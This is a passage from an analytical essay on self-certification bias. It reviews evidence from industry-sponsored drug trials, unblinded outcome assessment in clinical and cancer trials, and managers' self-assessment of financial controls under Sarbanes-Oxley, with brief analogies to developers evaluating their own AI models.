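The last figure is fragile because calculating it means counting each known unpublished trial 19 times. Oostrom calls it a rough calculation and reports large margins of error. The data support the view that publication bias explains a substantial part of the sponsorship effect. Whether publication bias explains nearly all of the effect depends on what the missing trials are like.

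Trial design seems to matter less. Among trials of the same pair of drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in length, dose, number of patients and initial severity of illness. The design differences that Oostrom could measure account for about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the 95% interval runs from −38% to 45%, so they might account for almost half. Oostrom could not measure some other differences, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

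Preregistration makes it harder to hide trials. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before the first patient joins and state what they will measure, so others can tell if a result is missing. A group of leading medical journals made this a condition of publication for trials starting from July 2005. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect was 0.22 for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones. It was close to zero for preregistered trials, but these make up only 12% of the sample, and the difference from the other trials is significant only at the 10% level.

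The fall cannot be credited to preregistration alone, because a US law of 2007 also required companies to report trial results, and attitudes to secrecy were shifting anyway. Registration also works only if someone follows it up. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials under the US law comply with it, and notes that nobody had ever received a fine. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on planning trials, add that the main outcome in a trial's register entry often differs from the one in its protocol.

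### Why a larger review found less

Other researchers have looked for the effect across many treatments and found much less. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. These studies compared commercially funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis, where all the trials address much the same question. The ratio of odds ratios (commercially funded trials over the rest) was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with both no exaggeration and a fairly substantial one.

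The average combines two groups of studies with different results. In the studies that recorded only who had paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which if anything points in the opposite direction. In those that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). However, there were only eight studies, the groups may differ in other ways, and Nejstgaard's team asks for confirmation.

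The same researchers are assembling a larger database, COMFIT, for that purpose. They describe its rationale in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues). Seven of the database's 17 studies had recorded who funded each trial but never published an analysis of the effect of funding. Including them guards against publication bias in the research on funding, since a team that looks for a funding effect and finds none may not write it up.

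COMFIT holds 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials after overlapping data were removed. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report an early ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from the largest contributing study alone, which supplies about a fifth of the data. They call this result preliminary and say it is not the primary analysis, which does not seem to have appeared yet. The early result may also share trials with the 2023 review, so it does not necessarily support the 0.88 independently.

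These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies control for different things. When a company's drug beats a weak alternative in a trial, Cochrane counts the result as favourable. Comparing trials within a meta-analysis removes most of the advantage of choosing a weak alternative, because those trials use similar treatments.

The studies also define the financial stake differently. Oostrom records which drug in a trial the funder makes. Under a simple split between commercial and other trials, a trial comparing two companies' drugs counts as commercially funded whichever company paid. Because the companies want opposite results, averaging these trials can hide a real effect. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.25 in pairs of drugs that only industry had tested and 0.16 in pairs that also had at least one unsponsored trial, which fits this explanation.

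Poor funding records add to the uncertainty. In COMFIT, 35% of trials have no reported funding source. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the funding sources in publications with those in protocols or registers. The two differed in a median of 45% of cases. Putting trials in the wrong funding group tends to pull a ratio comparing the groups towards 1.

The effect may also be unusually easy to find in trials of psychiatric drugs. Oostrom points out that doctors measure depression on a subjective scale, which leaves more leeway than a laboratory test, and the average trial in the sample dates from 2001, before journals required registration. The evidence suggests that sponsorship once made antidepressants look considerably better than they were, and that across medicine, trials open to a funder's influence probably exaggerate benefits by about a tenth on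 the odds ratio scale. Hróbjartsson and colleagues regard the link between industry funding and favourable conclusions as documented, but call the evidence for larger reported effects less certain.

### The case against "funding bias"

Some philosophers of science think the idea of funding bias is a mistake. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should abandon the term. The argument starts from Cochrane's definition of bias as a systematic error in results. On this view, showing that a feature of a trial causes bias requires identifying the mechanism, ruling out other explanations and demonstrating the error, and an association between funding and favourable results meets none of these requirements.

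Roig-Loscertales adds that the decisions usually blamed for bias are legitimate. A company may choose its comparator and outcome, and a trial that answers a convenient question can still answer it correctly. Regulators and ethics committees must also approve a trial before it starts, so companies do not make these decisions alone. If every company-funded trial is suspect, doctors should disbelieve most of what the leading medical journals print, which Roig-Loscertales considers absurd.

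The article's main evidence concerns ranibizumab, a drug for age-related blindness that was approved on the basis of two company-funded trials. A publicly funded trial later compared it with a far cheaper drug. Researchers then picked out the ranibizumab patients in that trial who would have qualified for the company's trials, and their results showed that the company had evidently not exaggerated the drug's benefit. Patients who matched the first company trial gained 9.8 letters on an eye chart, compared with 7.2 in the company's trial. Those who matched the second gained 10.8, compared with 11.3 in the company's trial.

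This is a fair test, but it covers only one drug and is an easy case for the company's side, because the regulator needed both trials and nobody could have hidden either. It also uses only the patients on ranibizumab, whereas Oostrom compares a drug's advantage over the other treatment in the same trial. Roig-Loscertales, who discloses past work in the pharmaceutical industry, writes that a convincing demonstration would have to test the same treatment in the same conditions under different funders. Oostrom's study, which the article does not discuss, comes close to doing this for dozens of combinations and finds a difference on average.

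The claim that funding does not distort a trial by itself holds up better. De Melo-Martín argues in *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* (2019) that where industry sponsorship damages research, it does so through mechanisms that can distort any research, whoever pays. In support of this, Nejstgaard and colleagues detected no effect from funding alone, but did detect one from the funder's opportunity to influence the trial. According to Roig-Loscertales, Sismondo takes the opposite view, that companies shape research through whole networks of contractors and writers, so looking for one faulty step in one trial will miss their influence.

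The dispute is partly about what "bias" means. Reutlinger (2020) argues in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?* that such research goes wrong exactly when researchers make false claims about how far their data support a hypothesis. In the invented example of four trials, each published trial passes that test if its researchers claim no more than their own data show. But the company's stake will still lead a doctor who reads the two published trials to overrate the drug. For someone who has to rely on a maker's evidence, that is the kind of bias that matters, even if every trial is sound.

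However, correcting for the bias requires knowing its mechanism. The philosopher Miriam Solomon has proposed dividing the benefits reported in company-funded trials by the average exaggeration. In Roig-Loscertales's account of the proposal, a drug that triples the chance of pain relief would count as raising it by a factor of 1.46, after division by an odds ratio of 2.05 from the Cochrane review. But Cochrane pooled how often studies favour their sponsors, not how much they overstate a benefit, so its ratios are unsuitable for this calculation. A uniform discount would also understate the benefit in the ranibizumab trials, which needed no correction, and would be too small for a company that had hidden three trials out of four.

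### Selection and misjudgement

Companies could produce all these patterns while judging their own drugs quite accurately, and some evidence suggests that they often do. A trial's planners must state how large a benefit they expect in order to work out how many patients to enrol. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size* found that planners of industry trials overestimated the benefit only slightly, while academic investigators seemed to do worse. Companies may simply have better early data, but people who had deceived themselves about their products would probably forecast less accurately.

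There is also little sign that companies rework their analyses until a drug passes. This would leave a cluster of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani found no such cluster among the main outcomes of drug trials in the US public register (*P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*). Oostrom found weak signs of clustering in published psychiatric trials, but to the same degree in sponsored and unsponsored arms.

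Researchers also seem to misjudge their results when they write their conclusions. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) examined the conclusions of 370 trials. These recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with non-profit funding and 51% of those with for-profit funding. Better drugs do not seem to explain the difference, since the odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding (2.0 to 14.4) after adjustment for the size of the benefit, side effects and trial quality. The interval is wide and the trials are now old, but Cochrane's reviewers found a similar tendency in six papers, where conclusions agreed with the results less often in industry studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98).

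Readers of a published trial can correct a slanted conclusion because the paper includes the numbers, but even impartial readers cannot account for a trial they have never heard of. An outsider assessing a maker's evidence, whether for a drug or a repaired AI model, therefore needs a list of the tests the maker planned and ran, as well as the results it chose to report.

The evidence on drug efficacy thus suggests that bias comes mainly from the choice of which rival treatment to test against and which results to publish. It is much weaker evidence that having a stake in the result does not affect measurement. Every trial in Oostrom's sample was double-blind, so the doctors who scored the patients were not supposed to know who was taking the sponsor's drug and had little chance to favour it.

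## Reading results when the assessor knows the treatment

Many trials cannot be double-blind, because a surgeon knows which operation a patient had and anyone can tell an infusion from a pill. Someone must still judge whether the wound has healed or the tumour has shrunk, and that person may hope for a particular result.

An assessor who knows the treatment can misread the results, an error medical researchers call observer bias or detection bias. It affects a single step of certification, when the assessor interprets the completed tests.

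Some trials have both blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients, which comes close to measuring the bias directly. Better treatments or easier cases cannot explain a consistent gap between the two sets of ratings. The unblinded assessors' extra knowledge is a weak explanation too, since knowing which dressing a patient received is no evidence of whether the wound has closed.

### Two readings of the same patients

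*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 randomised trials of this kind, with 4,391 patients. Each trial had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an ulcer had healed. About four in five outcomes depended heavily on the assessor's judgement, and none was as clear-cut as death.

For each trial, the team divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the one from the blinded assessors. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% on this scale. With risk ratios, the exaggeration was 22%.

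The unblinded assessors rated all patients more generously than the blinded assessors did, especially those who received the new treatment. In those patients they counted 421 failures, while the blinded assessors counted 649, so they missed or excused about a third. In the comparison groups they counted 563 failures, 18% fewer than the 686 the blinded assessors counted.

Misreading very few patients can produce a large bias. Suppose that 10 of 100 treated patients and 15 of 100 untreated patients fail to heal, which gives an odds ratio of 0.63. If an unblinded assessor records three of the ten unhealed treated patients as healed, the odds ratio falls to 0.43. Three lenient readings in 200 produce a ratio of odds ratios of 0.68. In the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the gap. High agreement between two assessors is therefore weak evidence that neither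 is biased.

The ratios varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4, and the unblinded reading was more favourable in 15 of the 21 trials. One of the other six trials compared a pill for an eye infection with an infusion of essentially the same drug. Its unblinded assessors strongly favoured the infusion, which was the older treatment, so they may have been biased against the new one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues included this trial in the average without adjustment. Counting its assessors' preference for the infusion as favouritism would have changed the average ratio to 0.57.

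The two readings also differed in more than blinding. Some unblinded clinicians examined the patient in person, for example, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. Every trial had at least one possible complication of this sort, but the team found no sign that these complications drove the result. In the 12 trials with the most detailed data on agreement between the two readings, the ratio was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94), a smaller but more precise estimate.

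Similar reviews of other kinds of outcome found bias in the same direction. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations on rating scales. For the time until an event, the ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

### Why a comparison of different trials found nothing

A much larger study, MetaBLIND, did not find the bias. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments within the same meta-analysis. Hróbjartsson helped to organise this study too, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

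The whole study covered 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. The analysis of assessors used 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, all with outcomes that required some judgement. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.86 to 1.18. The data are compatible with an average exaggeration of up to 14%, but not 36%.

Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised. Their main explanations were that blinding may matter less than researchers believe, or that comparing different trials may be an unreliable way to detect its effect. They added that the estimates may be too imprecise.

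The second explanation is somewhat plausible. Some trials imitate everyday practice, with a broad range of patients and little control over whether they take the treatment. These trials may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits, which would hide the bias. Trials that lose their blinding partway through, or that the researchers misclassified, would also pull the ratio towards 1. However, unblinded trials tend to have other weaknesses, which should exaggerate their benefits and make a bias easier to find.

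Trials with two sets of assessors are rare and may not be typical. Investigators may pay for a second reading mainly where they already expect bias, in which case 0.64 would overstate the bias in medicine as a whole.

Later syntheses have mostly supported the results of trials that used two sets of assessors. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, reviewed 41 studies, 34 comparing different trials and 7 making comparisons within trials. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93). They called the effect on other outcomes uncertain.

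Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found a smaller bias. Their ratio from comparisons within trials was 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), and they had only moderate certainty in it. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82, but the one such study that adjusted for other weaknesses gave 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). That study's counts of trials and meta-analyses match MetaBLIND's.

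These reviews draw on overlapping studies, so they do not confirm one another independently. The design with two sets of assessors is still the better test of cause, and it supports the view that the bias is real when outcomes depend on judgement. The average size of the bias is much less certain, with estimates from 14% to 36% on the odds ratio scale.

### Cancer scans read twice

Cancer trials provide far more double readings. The doctors who run the trial at each hospital read their patients' scans, usually knowing who received which drug. In some trials, a central panel of radiologists then reads the same scans without that information. Both groups follow written criteria for how much a tumour must shrink to count as a response or grow to count as progression.

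Researchers mostly compare response rates and progression-free survival. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink enough to count as a response. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. A hazard ratio compares how quickly this happens in two groups, and a value below 1 favours the new drug.

In large randomised (phase 3) trials, the two readings agree closely on average. *Systematic bias between blinded independent central review and local assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) pooled 76 such trials with 45,688 patients. The central panels' hazard ratios were 1.01 times those of the local doctors (0.99 to 1.02), so the local doctors exaggerated the treatments' benefit by about 1% on average, or about 2% at the upper end of the interval. For response rates, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.02 (0.97 to 1.07). There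 was no significant gap even in trials where the local doctors knew which treatment each patient received.

Individual trials were less reassuring, because in 17 of the 76 one reading showed a statistically significant benefit and the other did not. But in 9 of those 17, the central panel found the benefit, which suggests that ordinary disagreement about scans caused many of the conflicts.

In a recent trial of the breast cancer drug Trodelvy, the apparent benefit depended on who judged whether the disease had progressed. CURE (2025) reported that, by the central panel's reading, median time without progression was 8.3 months on both Trodelvy and chemotherapy. By the local doctors' reading, it was 8.4 months on Trodelvy and 6.4 months on chemotherapy. Pharmacy Times' *Sacituzumab Govitecan Shows Early Signs of Benefit in HR+/HER2− Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2025) reports a hazard ratio of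 0.78 (p = 0.008) for the local doctors' reading. The trial officially failed because its main result was based on the central reading. One trial cannot show which reading was more accurate.

Averages for particular cancers are similar to the overall average. In 24 trials of metastatic breast cancer with 13,168 patients, Jacobs, Molinelli and colleagues (2024) found that the ratio between the two readings' hazard ratios was 0.97 (0.85 to 1.10), a range that allows for a modest bias in either direction. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* also found close agreement.

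The results differ in smaller, earlier (phase 2) trials. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, divided the response rate reported by local doctors by the rate from central reviewers for 31 groups of patients in these trials. The average ratio was 1.24 (1.005 to 1.478), so local doctors reported about a quarter more responses than central reviewers did. The same calculation for progression-free survival gave 1.05, which is indistinguishable from no bias.

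One extreme group, from a kidney cancer trial, accounts for much of the 1.24. Local doctors counted 21 responses in that group, and the central panel counted 5. Without it, the average of the published figures is about 1.14, and the median for all 31 groups is 1.09. The overstatement probably exists, but it is much smaller in a typical trial than the headline figure.

Most of these phase 2 trials had no comparison group, which helps to explain why the bias mattered there. Dello Russo and Navarra describe an earlier analysis of 18 phase 3 trials in which local doctors reported the higher response rate in 31 of 36 groups, by 4.6 percentage points on average. The doctors were optimistic about patients on both the new drug and the old one. If doctors add five points to response rates of 30% and 20%, the difference between the drugs is still ten points. In a trial of one drug alone, the same error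 makes the reported response rate five points too high.

A comparison group only partly guards against bias, since the unblinded assessors in Hróbjartsson's trials were more generous to one group than to the other. But a developer who reports only how often a repaired AI model passes doesn't even have a comparison group.

### When the central reading is wrong

The central panel is an imperfect standard. It often sees only the scans and not the patient, so it can miss someone whose cancer is plainly getting worse without visible growth on the scans. It can also lose patients because of the local doctor's decisions.

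Suppose 100 patients start a drug, and after three months their doctors decide that the cancer has progressed in 20 of them. Those 20 switch to another treatment, and the trial stops scanning them. The central panel sees no progression on their last scans and records them as "censored", meaning that their later course is unknown. Of the other 80 patients, 32 progress by month six. The panel assumes that the 20 would have done as well as the other 80, and estimates that 60% of patients are free of progression (48 of 80).

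But the doctors probably had reasons for their decision. If 16 of the 20 would have progressed by month six, the true figure is 52%. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because a patient's absence is a sign of how the patient was doing. If it happens equally in both groups, the comparison between drugs may still be valid. If it happens more often in one group, the central reading will favour that group, even though every panel member is blinded and honest.

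Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, warn that informative censoring could hide a bias among local doctors. They studied only unblinded trials, where the bias should be easiest to find. Local doctors slightly exaggerated the benefit for progression-free survival, with a ratio of hazard ratios of 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98), but not for response rates, where the ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09). Funada and colleagues report that a review by Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, found the same pattern.

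The close agreement on response rates in randomised trials is better evidence of impartial reading than the agreement on progression. Zhang and colleagues point out that both sides judge response before the local doctor declares progression, so informative censoring should not affect response rates.

Missing results are harder to dismiss. Of the unblinded trials that used both readings, only 62% reported both for progression-free survival, and only 54% reported both for response. Funada's team sent 121 emails asking for details and received usable data from one author. If sponsors prefer not to publish conflicting readings, the published trials will show less bias than there is.

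### Vague and well-defined outcomes

Measuring a tumour by written criteria takes less judgement than forming a general impression of whether a patient has improved. The bias was small in randomised cancer trials and larger in Hróbjartsson's trials, which fits the idea that assessors are more biased when outcomes are vague. Murrie's forensic experts showed a smaller gap on the more structured of their two instruments, which also fits this idea.

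Direct tests of the idea are inconclusive. Both large studies graded outcomes by how much they depend on judgement, but they used different scales. A ratio below 1 means unblinded assessment exaggerated the benefit.

| Dependence on judgement | Same patients, two assessors (Hróbjartsson and colleagues) | Different trials (Moustgaard and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No trials | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) |
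| Moderate | 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |
| High | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95) | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |

The trials with two assessors show the expected trend, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.27). The comparison of different trials shows, if anything, the opposite trend. Researchers disagree about which cancer outcome is vaguer. Funada's team suggests that progression leaves more to judgement than response, which would explain why local doctors exaggerated only progression. Dello Russo and Navarra, who found the reverse, suggest that response is harder to judge.

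Cancer trials also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the criteria. Local doctors who know that a panel will read the same scans have a reason to be careful, and how they behave without that check is unknown. This matters because *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found blinded central review in only 47% of 237 trials. Trials that succeeded were also more likely to report who had read the scans and whether the readers were blinded.

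The evidence reasonably supports blinding whoever judges a vague outcome, such as whether an AI model's partial refusal of a dangerous request counts as a pass. There is much less support for the claim that a precise scoring rule makes blinding unnecessary. Consensus decisions may be another safeguard, since unblinded assessors in one of Hróbjartsson's trials decided by consensus and showed no bias (1.06, 0.79 to 1.43), though that may have been luck.

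### Knowing the treatment and having a stake in it

An assessor who knows which treatment a patient received may have nothing to gain from its success. Blinding stops both hope and self-interest from affecting the reading, because an assessor who cannot tell which patients had the new drug cannot favour them. The difference between blinded and unblinded readings therefore includes any effect of self-interest, but the trials did not record what the assessors stood to gain.

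Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in running the trial, as a rough proxy for how much the assessor cared about its success. They found no link between involvement and bias (p = 0.60), but with only 21 very varied trials, they could have missed a substantial one. They still expect assessors with a strong preference to be more biased than the average, because some assessors in the sample were probably neutral. They therefore advise against using 0.64 as a standard correction.

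The cancer trials also provide little evidence about the effect of financial interest. Companies funded 73 of Zhang's 76 trials, which leaves too few others for a useful comparison. The hospital doctors who read the scans also have a different stake from the companies. They may badly want a patient's tumour to shrink, but they seldom have a bonus or a launch date that depends on the measurement.

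## Companies grading their own financial controls and repairs

Financial controls are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. Managers who assess their own company's controls often gain or lose money by the result, unlike doctors who read cancer scans, because investors tend to demand a higher return from a company that admits its controls do not work. US law requires managers to certify these controls every year, but requires only some companies to have an outside auditor test them too. Researchers can therefore compare self-certification with checks by company-paid auditors on a large scale.

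### Who has to be checked

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404(a) of the act, managers must state in each annual report whether the company's controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) adds an attestation, in which the company's auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion.

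Small and new companies do not need an attestation. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the exemption depends mainly on a company's public float, which is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float below $75 million are exempt. Since 2020, companies with a float of up to $700 million have also been exempt if their annual revenue is below $100 million. Most newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

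Exempt companies still have some outside scrutiny. An auditor checks their accounts and has to understand their controls well enough to do so, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, explains in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). If the auditor comes across a serious weakness, it must tell the managers and the board's audit committee in writing. But it does not have to look for weaknesses, and it publishes no opinion on the controls. Comparisons between exempt and non-exempt companies therefore probably understate the effect of having no outside scrutiny at all.

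### Three grades of fault

Accountants sort faults in controls into three grades. A control deficiency is any flaw in a control's design or operation that could let an error through. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that a major misstatement will go unnoticed.

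The boundary between a significant deficiency and a material weakness matters most, because a company can call its controls effective with a dozen significant deficiencies but not with even one material weakness.

Suppose one employee can both add suppliers to the payment system and pay them, and so could pay a supplier that does not exist. If the employee handles small sums and a manager reads the bank statement every week, this may be only a control deficiency. If the sums are large and nobody reads the statement, it is probably a material weakness. In cases between these, someone has to estimate how likely an error is to go undetected and how large it might be. The company must disclose a material weakness publicly but can report a lesser deficiency internally, so a manager can avoid public disclosure by making either estimate slightly lower.

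### Who found the faults and who marked them down

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham obtained records from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005, the first years of attestation. Bentley University, where both worked, summarizes their main results in *Why We Need Independent Auditors*. Auditors, rather than managers, detected 72% of the control deficiencies. When managers found a deficiency, they often rated it as less severe than the auditor did. Many companies whose controls passed the audit had numerous lesser flaws that the public never heard about.

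The 72% is easy to overinterpret because it depends on who tests first. Suppose there are 100 faults, and managers and auditors each find 60% of those not yet found when they test. If the auditors test first, they find 60 and the managers find 24 of the remaining 40, so the auditors are credited with 60 of the 84 known faults, or 71%. If the managers test first, the auditors' share is 29%, even though both groups are as skilled and honest as before.

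The law has the auditor assess controls that managers should already have assessed, which suggests that managers usually go first. If they did so here, they missed at least 72% of the faults eventually found. That could reflect a lack of effort more than bias, because managers who know that an auditor will test everything anyway have little reason to duplicate the work. Both managers and auditors were also new to the job in 2004. The figure is weak evidence of what managers would find on their own.

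The grading is better evidence of bias because managers and auditors were looking at the same fault in the same company. SEC staff reported a similar pattern when they reviewed earlier research in 2011. According to the summary in the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Report Recommends No New SOX 404(b) Exemptions* (2011), companies had initially given a lower severity grade to most of the faults that auditors classed as significant deficiencies or material weaknesses. The staff's review probably included Bedard and Graham's research, so it may not be separate confirmation.

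The staff's version of the finding also has a statistical problem, because it starts from faults that the auditor graded as serious, and a manager who disagrees about those will mostly have graded them lower. If an auditor and a manager each called 50 of 100 faults serious at random, the manager would have called about 25 of the auditor's 50 serious faults minor. Half the serious faults would then look "downgraded" even though neither grader was lenient. A fair test would also count the faults that managers called serious and auditors called minor. Bedard and Graham's finding about faults that managers detected is less exposed to this problem because it does not select faults by the auditor's grade.

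A gap also does not show which side was right. A manager may know of a second control that would catch the error. Some of the gap may come from the auditor's caution, since an auditor who passes weak controls may later face a lawsuit or a critical inspection. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if managers' interest in a clean report affected their grading, and it appears at a step on which the drug trials provided little evidence.

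### Why the published verdicts agree

Almost none of this disagreement becomes public. In data for the financial years 2021 to 2024, the SEC found only two cases where managers and auditors published different conclusions about the same company's controls.

That near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that managers judge impartially. The auditor tells managers about any material weakness it finds, and if they leave it out of their assessment, the auditor must point this out in its own report. Managers who first rated the weakness as less serious therefore have a strong reason to change their rating before publication. Because the published reports show only the managers' final ratings, researchers need the working papers, as Bedard and Graham had, to detect bias in the original ones.

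The published verdicts are also misleading when one compares companies with and without attestation. The SEC's figures, rearranged here, cover companies of three sizes.

| Company size | Attestation | Managers reported ineffective controls (2021–2024) | Accounts later needed a major correction (2021–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Required | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Middle | Usually required | 15.7% | 4.8% |
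| Smallest | Exempt | 41.8% | 5.4% |

The last column leaves out newly listed companies in the middle and smallest groups. Those companies corrected their accounts far more often (14.7%), partly because a 2021 accounting problem affected shell companies set up to buy other businesses.

Managers of companies exempt from auditor attestation rate their own controls ineffective more than twice as often as managers of middle-sized companies. This doesn't by itself show that self-certifiers are harsher judges, because small companies have fewer accountants and weaker controls, and so more weaknesses to report. Attestation also affects the rate among companies that are audited. If an auditor finds a material weakness in June and the company repairs it by December, the year-end report need not mention it. Managers who expect an audit may also strengthen controls before anyone tests them.

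Corrections to accounts give indirect evidence of how many weaknesses the exempt companies did not admit, because a major error often means that a control failed. The exempt companies corrected their accounts only slightly more often than the middle group, which does not suggest concealment on a huge scale. However, many exempt companies have little or no revenue, so they have few sales to misstate.

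### How many clean reports are wrong

According to the law blog Freewritings, *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that about 9.3% of the exempt companies that called their controls effective had ineffective ones, and that attestation would lower that share to 5.8%.

These percentages are shares of bad certificates, like those in the invented example of a lenient checker and a strict one, so they have to be converted to odds to compare the checkers. The odds that a clean report is wrong are 9.3 to 90.7 without attestation and 5.8 to 94.2 with it, a ratio of about 1.7. If attestation changed nothing except how faults are judged, managers on their own would clear faulty controls about 1.7 times as often as managers whose assessments are also checked by an auditor. That figure probably overstates the bias in judgement, because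 attestation also leads companies to find and repair faults they would otherwise miss, and missing a fault is not lenient judgement.

The estimate is also less reliable than a count would be. No auditor had tested the exempt companies' controls, so Ge and colleagues had to infer which companies were misreporting, which they call suspected misreporting. If their method wrongly suspects some honest companies, part of the 9.3% comes from those mistakes. On these figures, attestation also removes fewer than four in ten of the wrong certificates.

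Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. Ge and colleagues weigh this saving against $719 million in lower operating performance, because companies did not repair weaknesses they had not reported, and $935 million in share price declines that honest reports would have caused sooner.

The $388 million must be the saving across 5,302 annual reports, though Freewritings describe it as the saving for 5,302 exempt firms. The SEC gives the study's estimate of the saving as $73,165 per company per year, and multiplying that by 5,302 gives almost exactly $388 million. Most companies presumably appear several times in the count.

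The $719 million is a real loss if the estimate is right, since the companies performed worse than they might have. The $935 million is mostly a matter of timing. Shares stayed too expensive for a while, so people who bought them lost and people who sold them gained. That is unfair to the buyers but does not destroy wealth to the same extent, so it would be wrong to add the two figures and compare a $1.65 billion cost with the $388 million saving. The $719 million alone is nearly twice the saving, but it depends on identifying the right companies as misreporters and on attributing their later performance to the unrepaired controls rather than to whatever made the controls bad.

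The exemption saves money for shareholders of every exempt company, but the costs fall on shareholders of the minority that misreported. A typical exempt company can therefore be right that attestation is not worth its price, even if the exemption does more harm than good overall.

### Studies that found no benefit

The $75 million line should allow a stronger test, a natural experiment on companies close to it. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting researchers, who summarised their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, estimated what happens at the line using companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Some companies on either side did not follow the general rule, so the team used a company's position relative to the line to predict whether it had an attestation, a method called a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

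The study found that companies with attestation paid about 50% more in audit fees, but their accounts were no more reliable, as measured by later corrections and unusual accounting adjustments. The study also tested whether a reported fault in controls predicted a later correction to the accounts, which is a reasonable way to judge whether the report was informative. Reports made by managers alone predicted corrections no worse than reports checked by an auditor.

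This design deserves more weight than a comparison of all small companies with all large ones. A known weakness is that some companies appear to have kept their float just under $75 million to avoid the rule. The SEC cites research that found an unusual number of companies just below the line from 2003 to 2009 and almost no such crowding from 2010 to 2015. Companies that try to avoid an audit may differ from those that accept one, which would make the two sides of the line less comparable. The sample also covers a wide range of floats, with the largest companies five times the size of the smallest.

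McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues studied the 2020 exemption in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (first posted in 2019, revised in 2024). They compared companies below the new $100 million revenue line with companies just above it, before and after the change. If attestation had been keeping managers honest or controls sound, reporting or controls should have got worse below the line. The team found no evidence that they did. Newly exempt companies did not report more material weaknesses, and their accounts did not contain more misstatements.

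The result for material weaknesses is hard to interpret because, after the exemption, only managers were reporting them. Suppose that controls deteriorate once the auditor stops testing them, so that the number of companies with material weaknesses rises from 20 in 100 to 25, but managers now report only four in five of them. A researcher counting the reports would still find 20, because the managers' leniency would exactly offset the decline in controls. The effects of self-certification bias can go undetected in this way whenever the measure of quality comes from the self-certifier.

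This problem affects misstatements less, because the auditor still checks the accounts. But errors can take years to emerge, and low-revenue companies, many of them biotechnology firms without a product to sell, already had fewer errors. These companies had also recently been through attestation, so their controls may have stayed in good order for a while out of habit. The study is reasonable evidence that the 2020 exemption did no great short-term damage at such companies, but it does not show that managers working alone grade faults as strictly as an auditor would.

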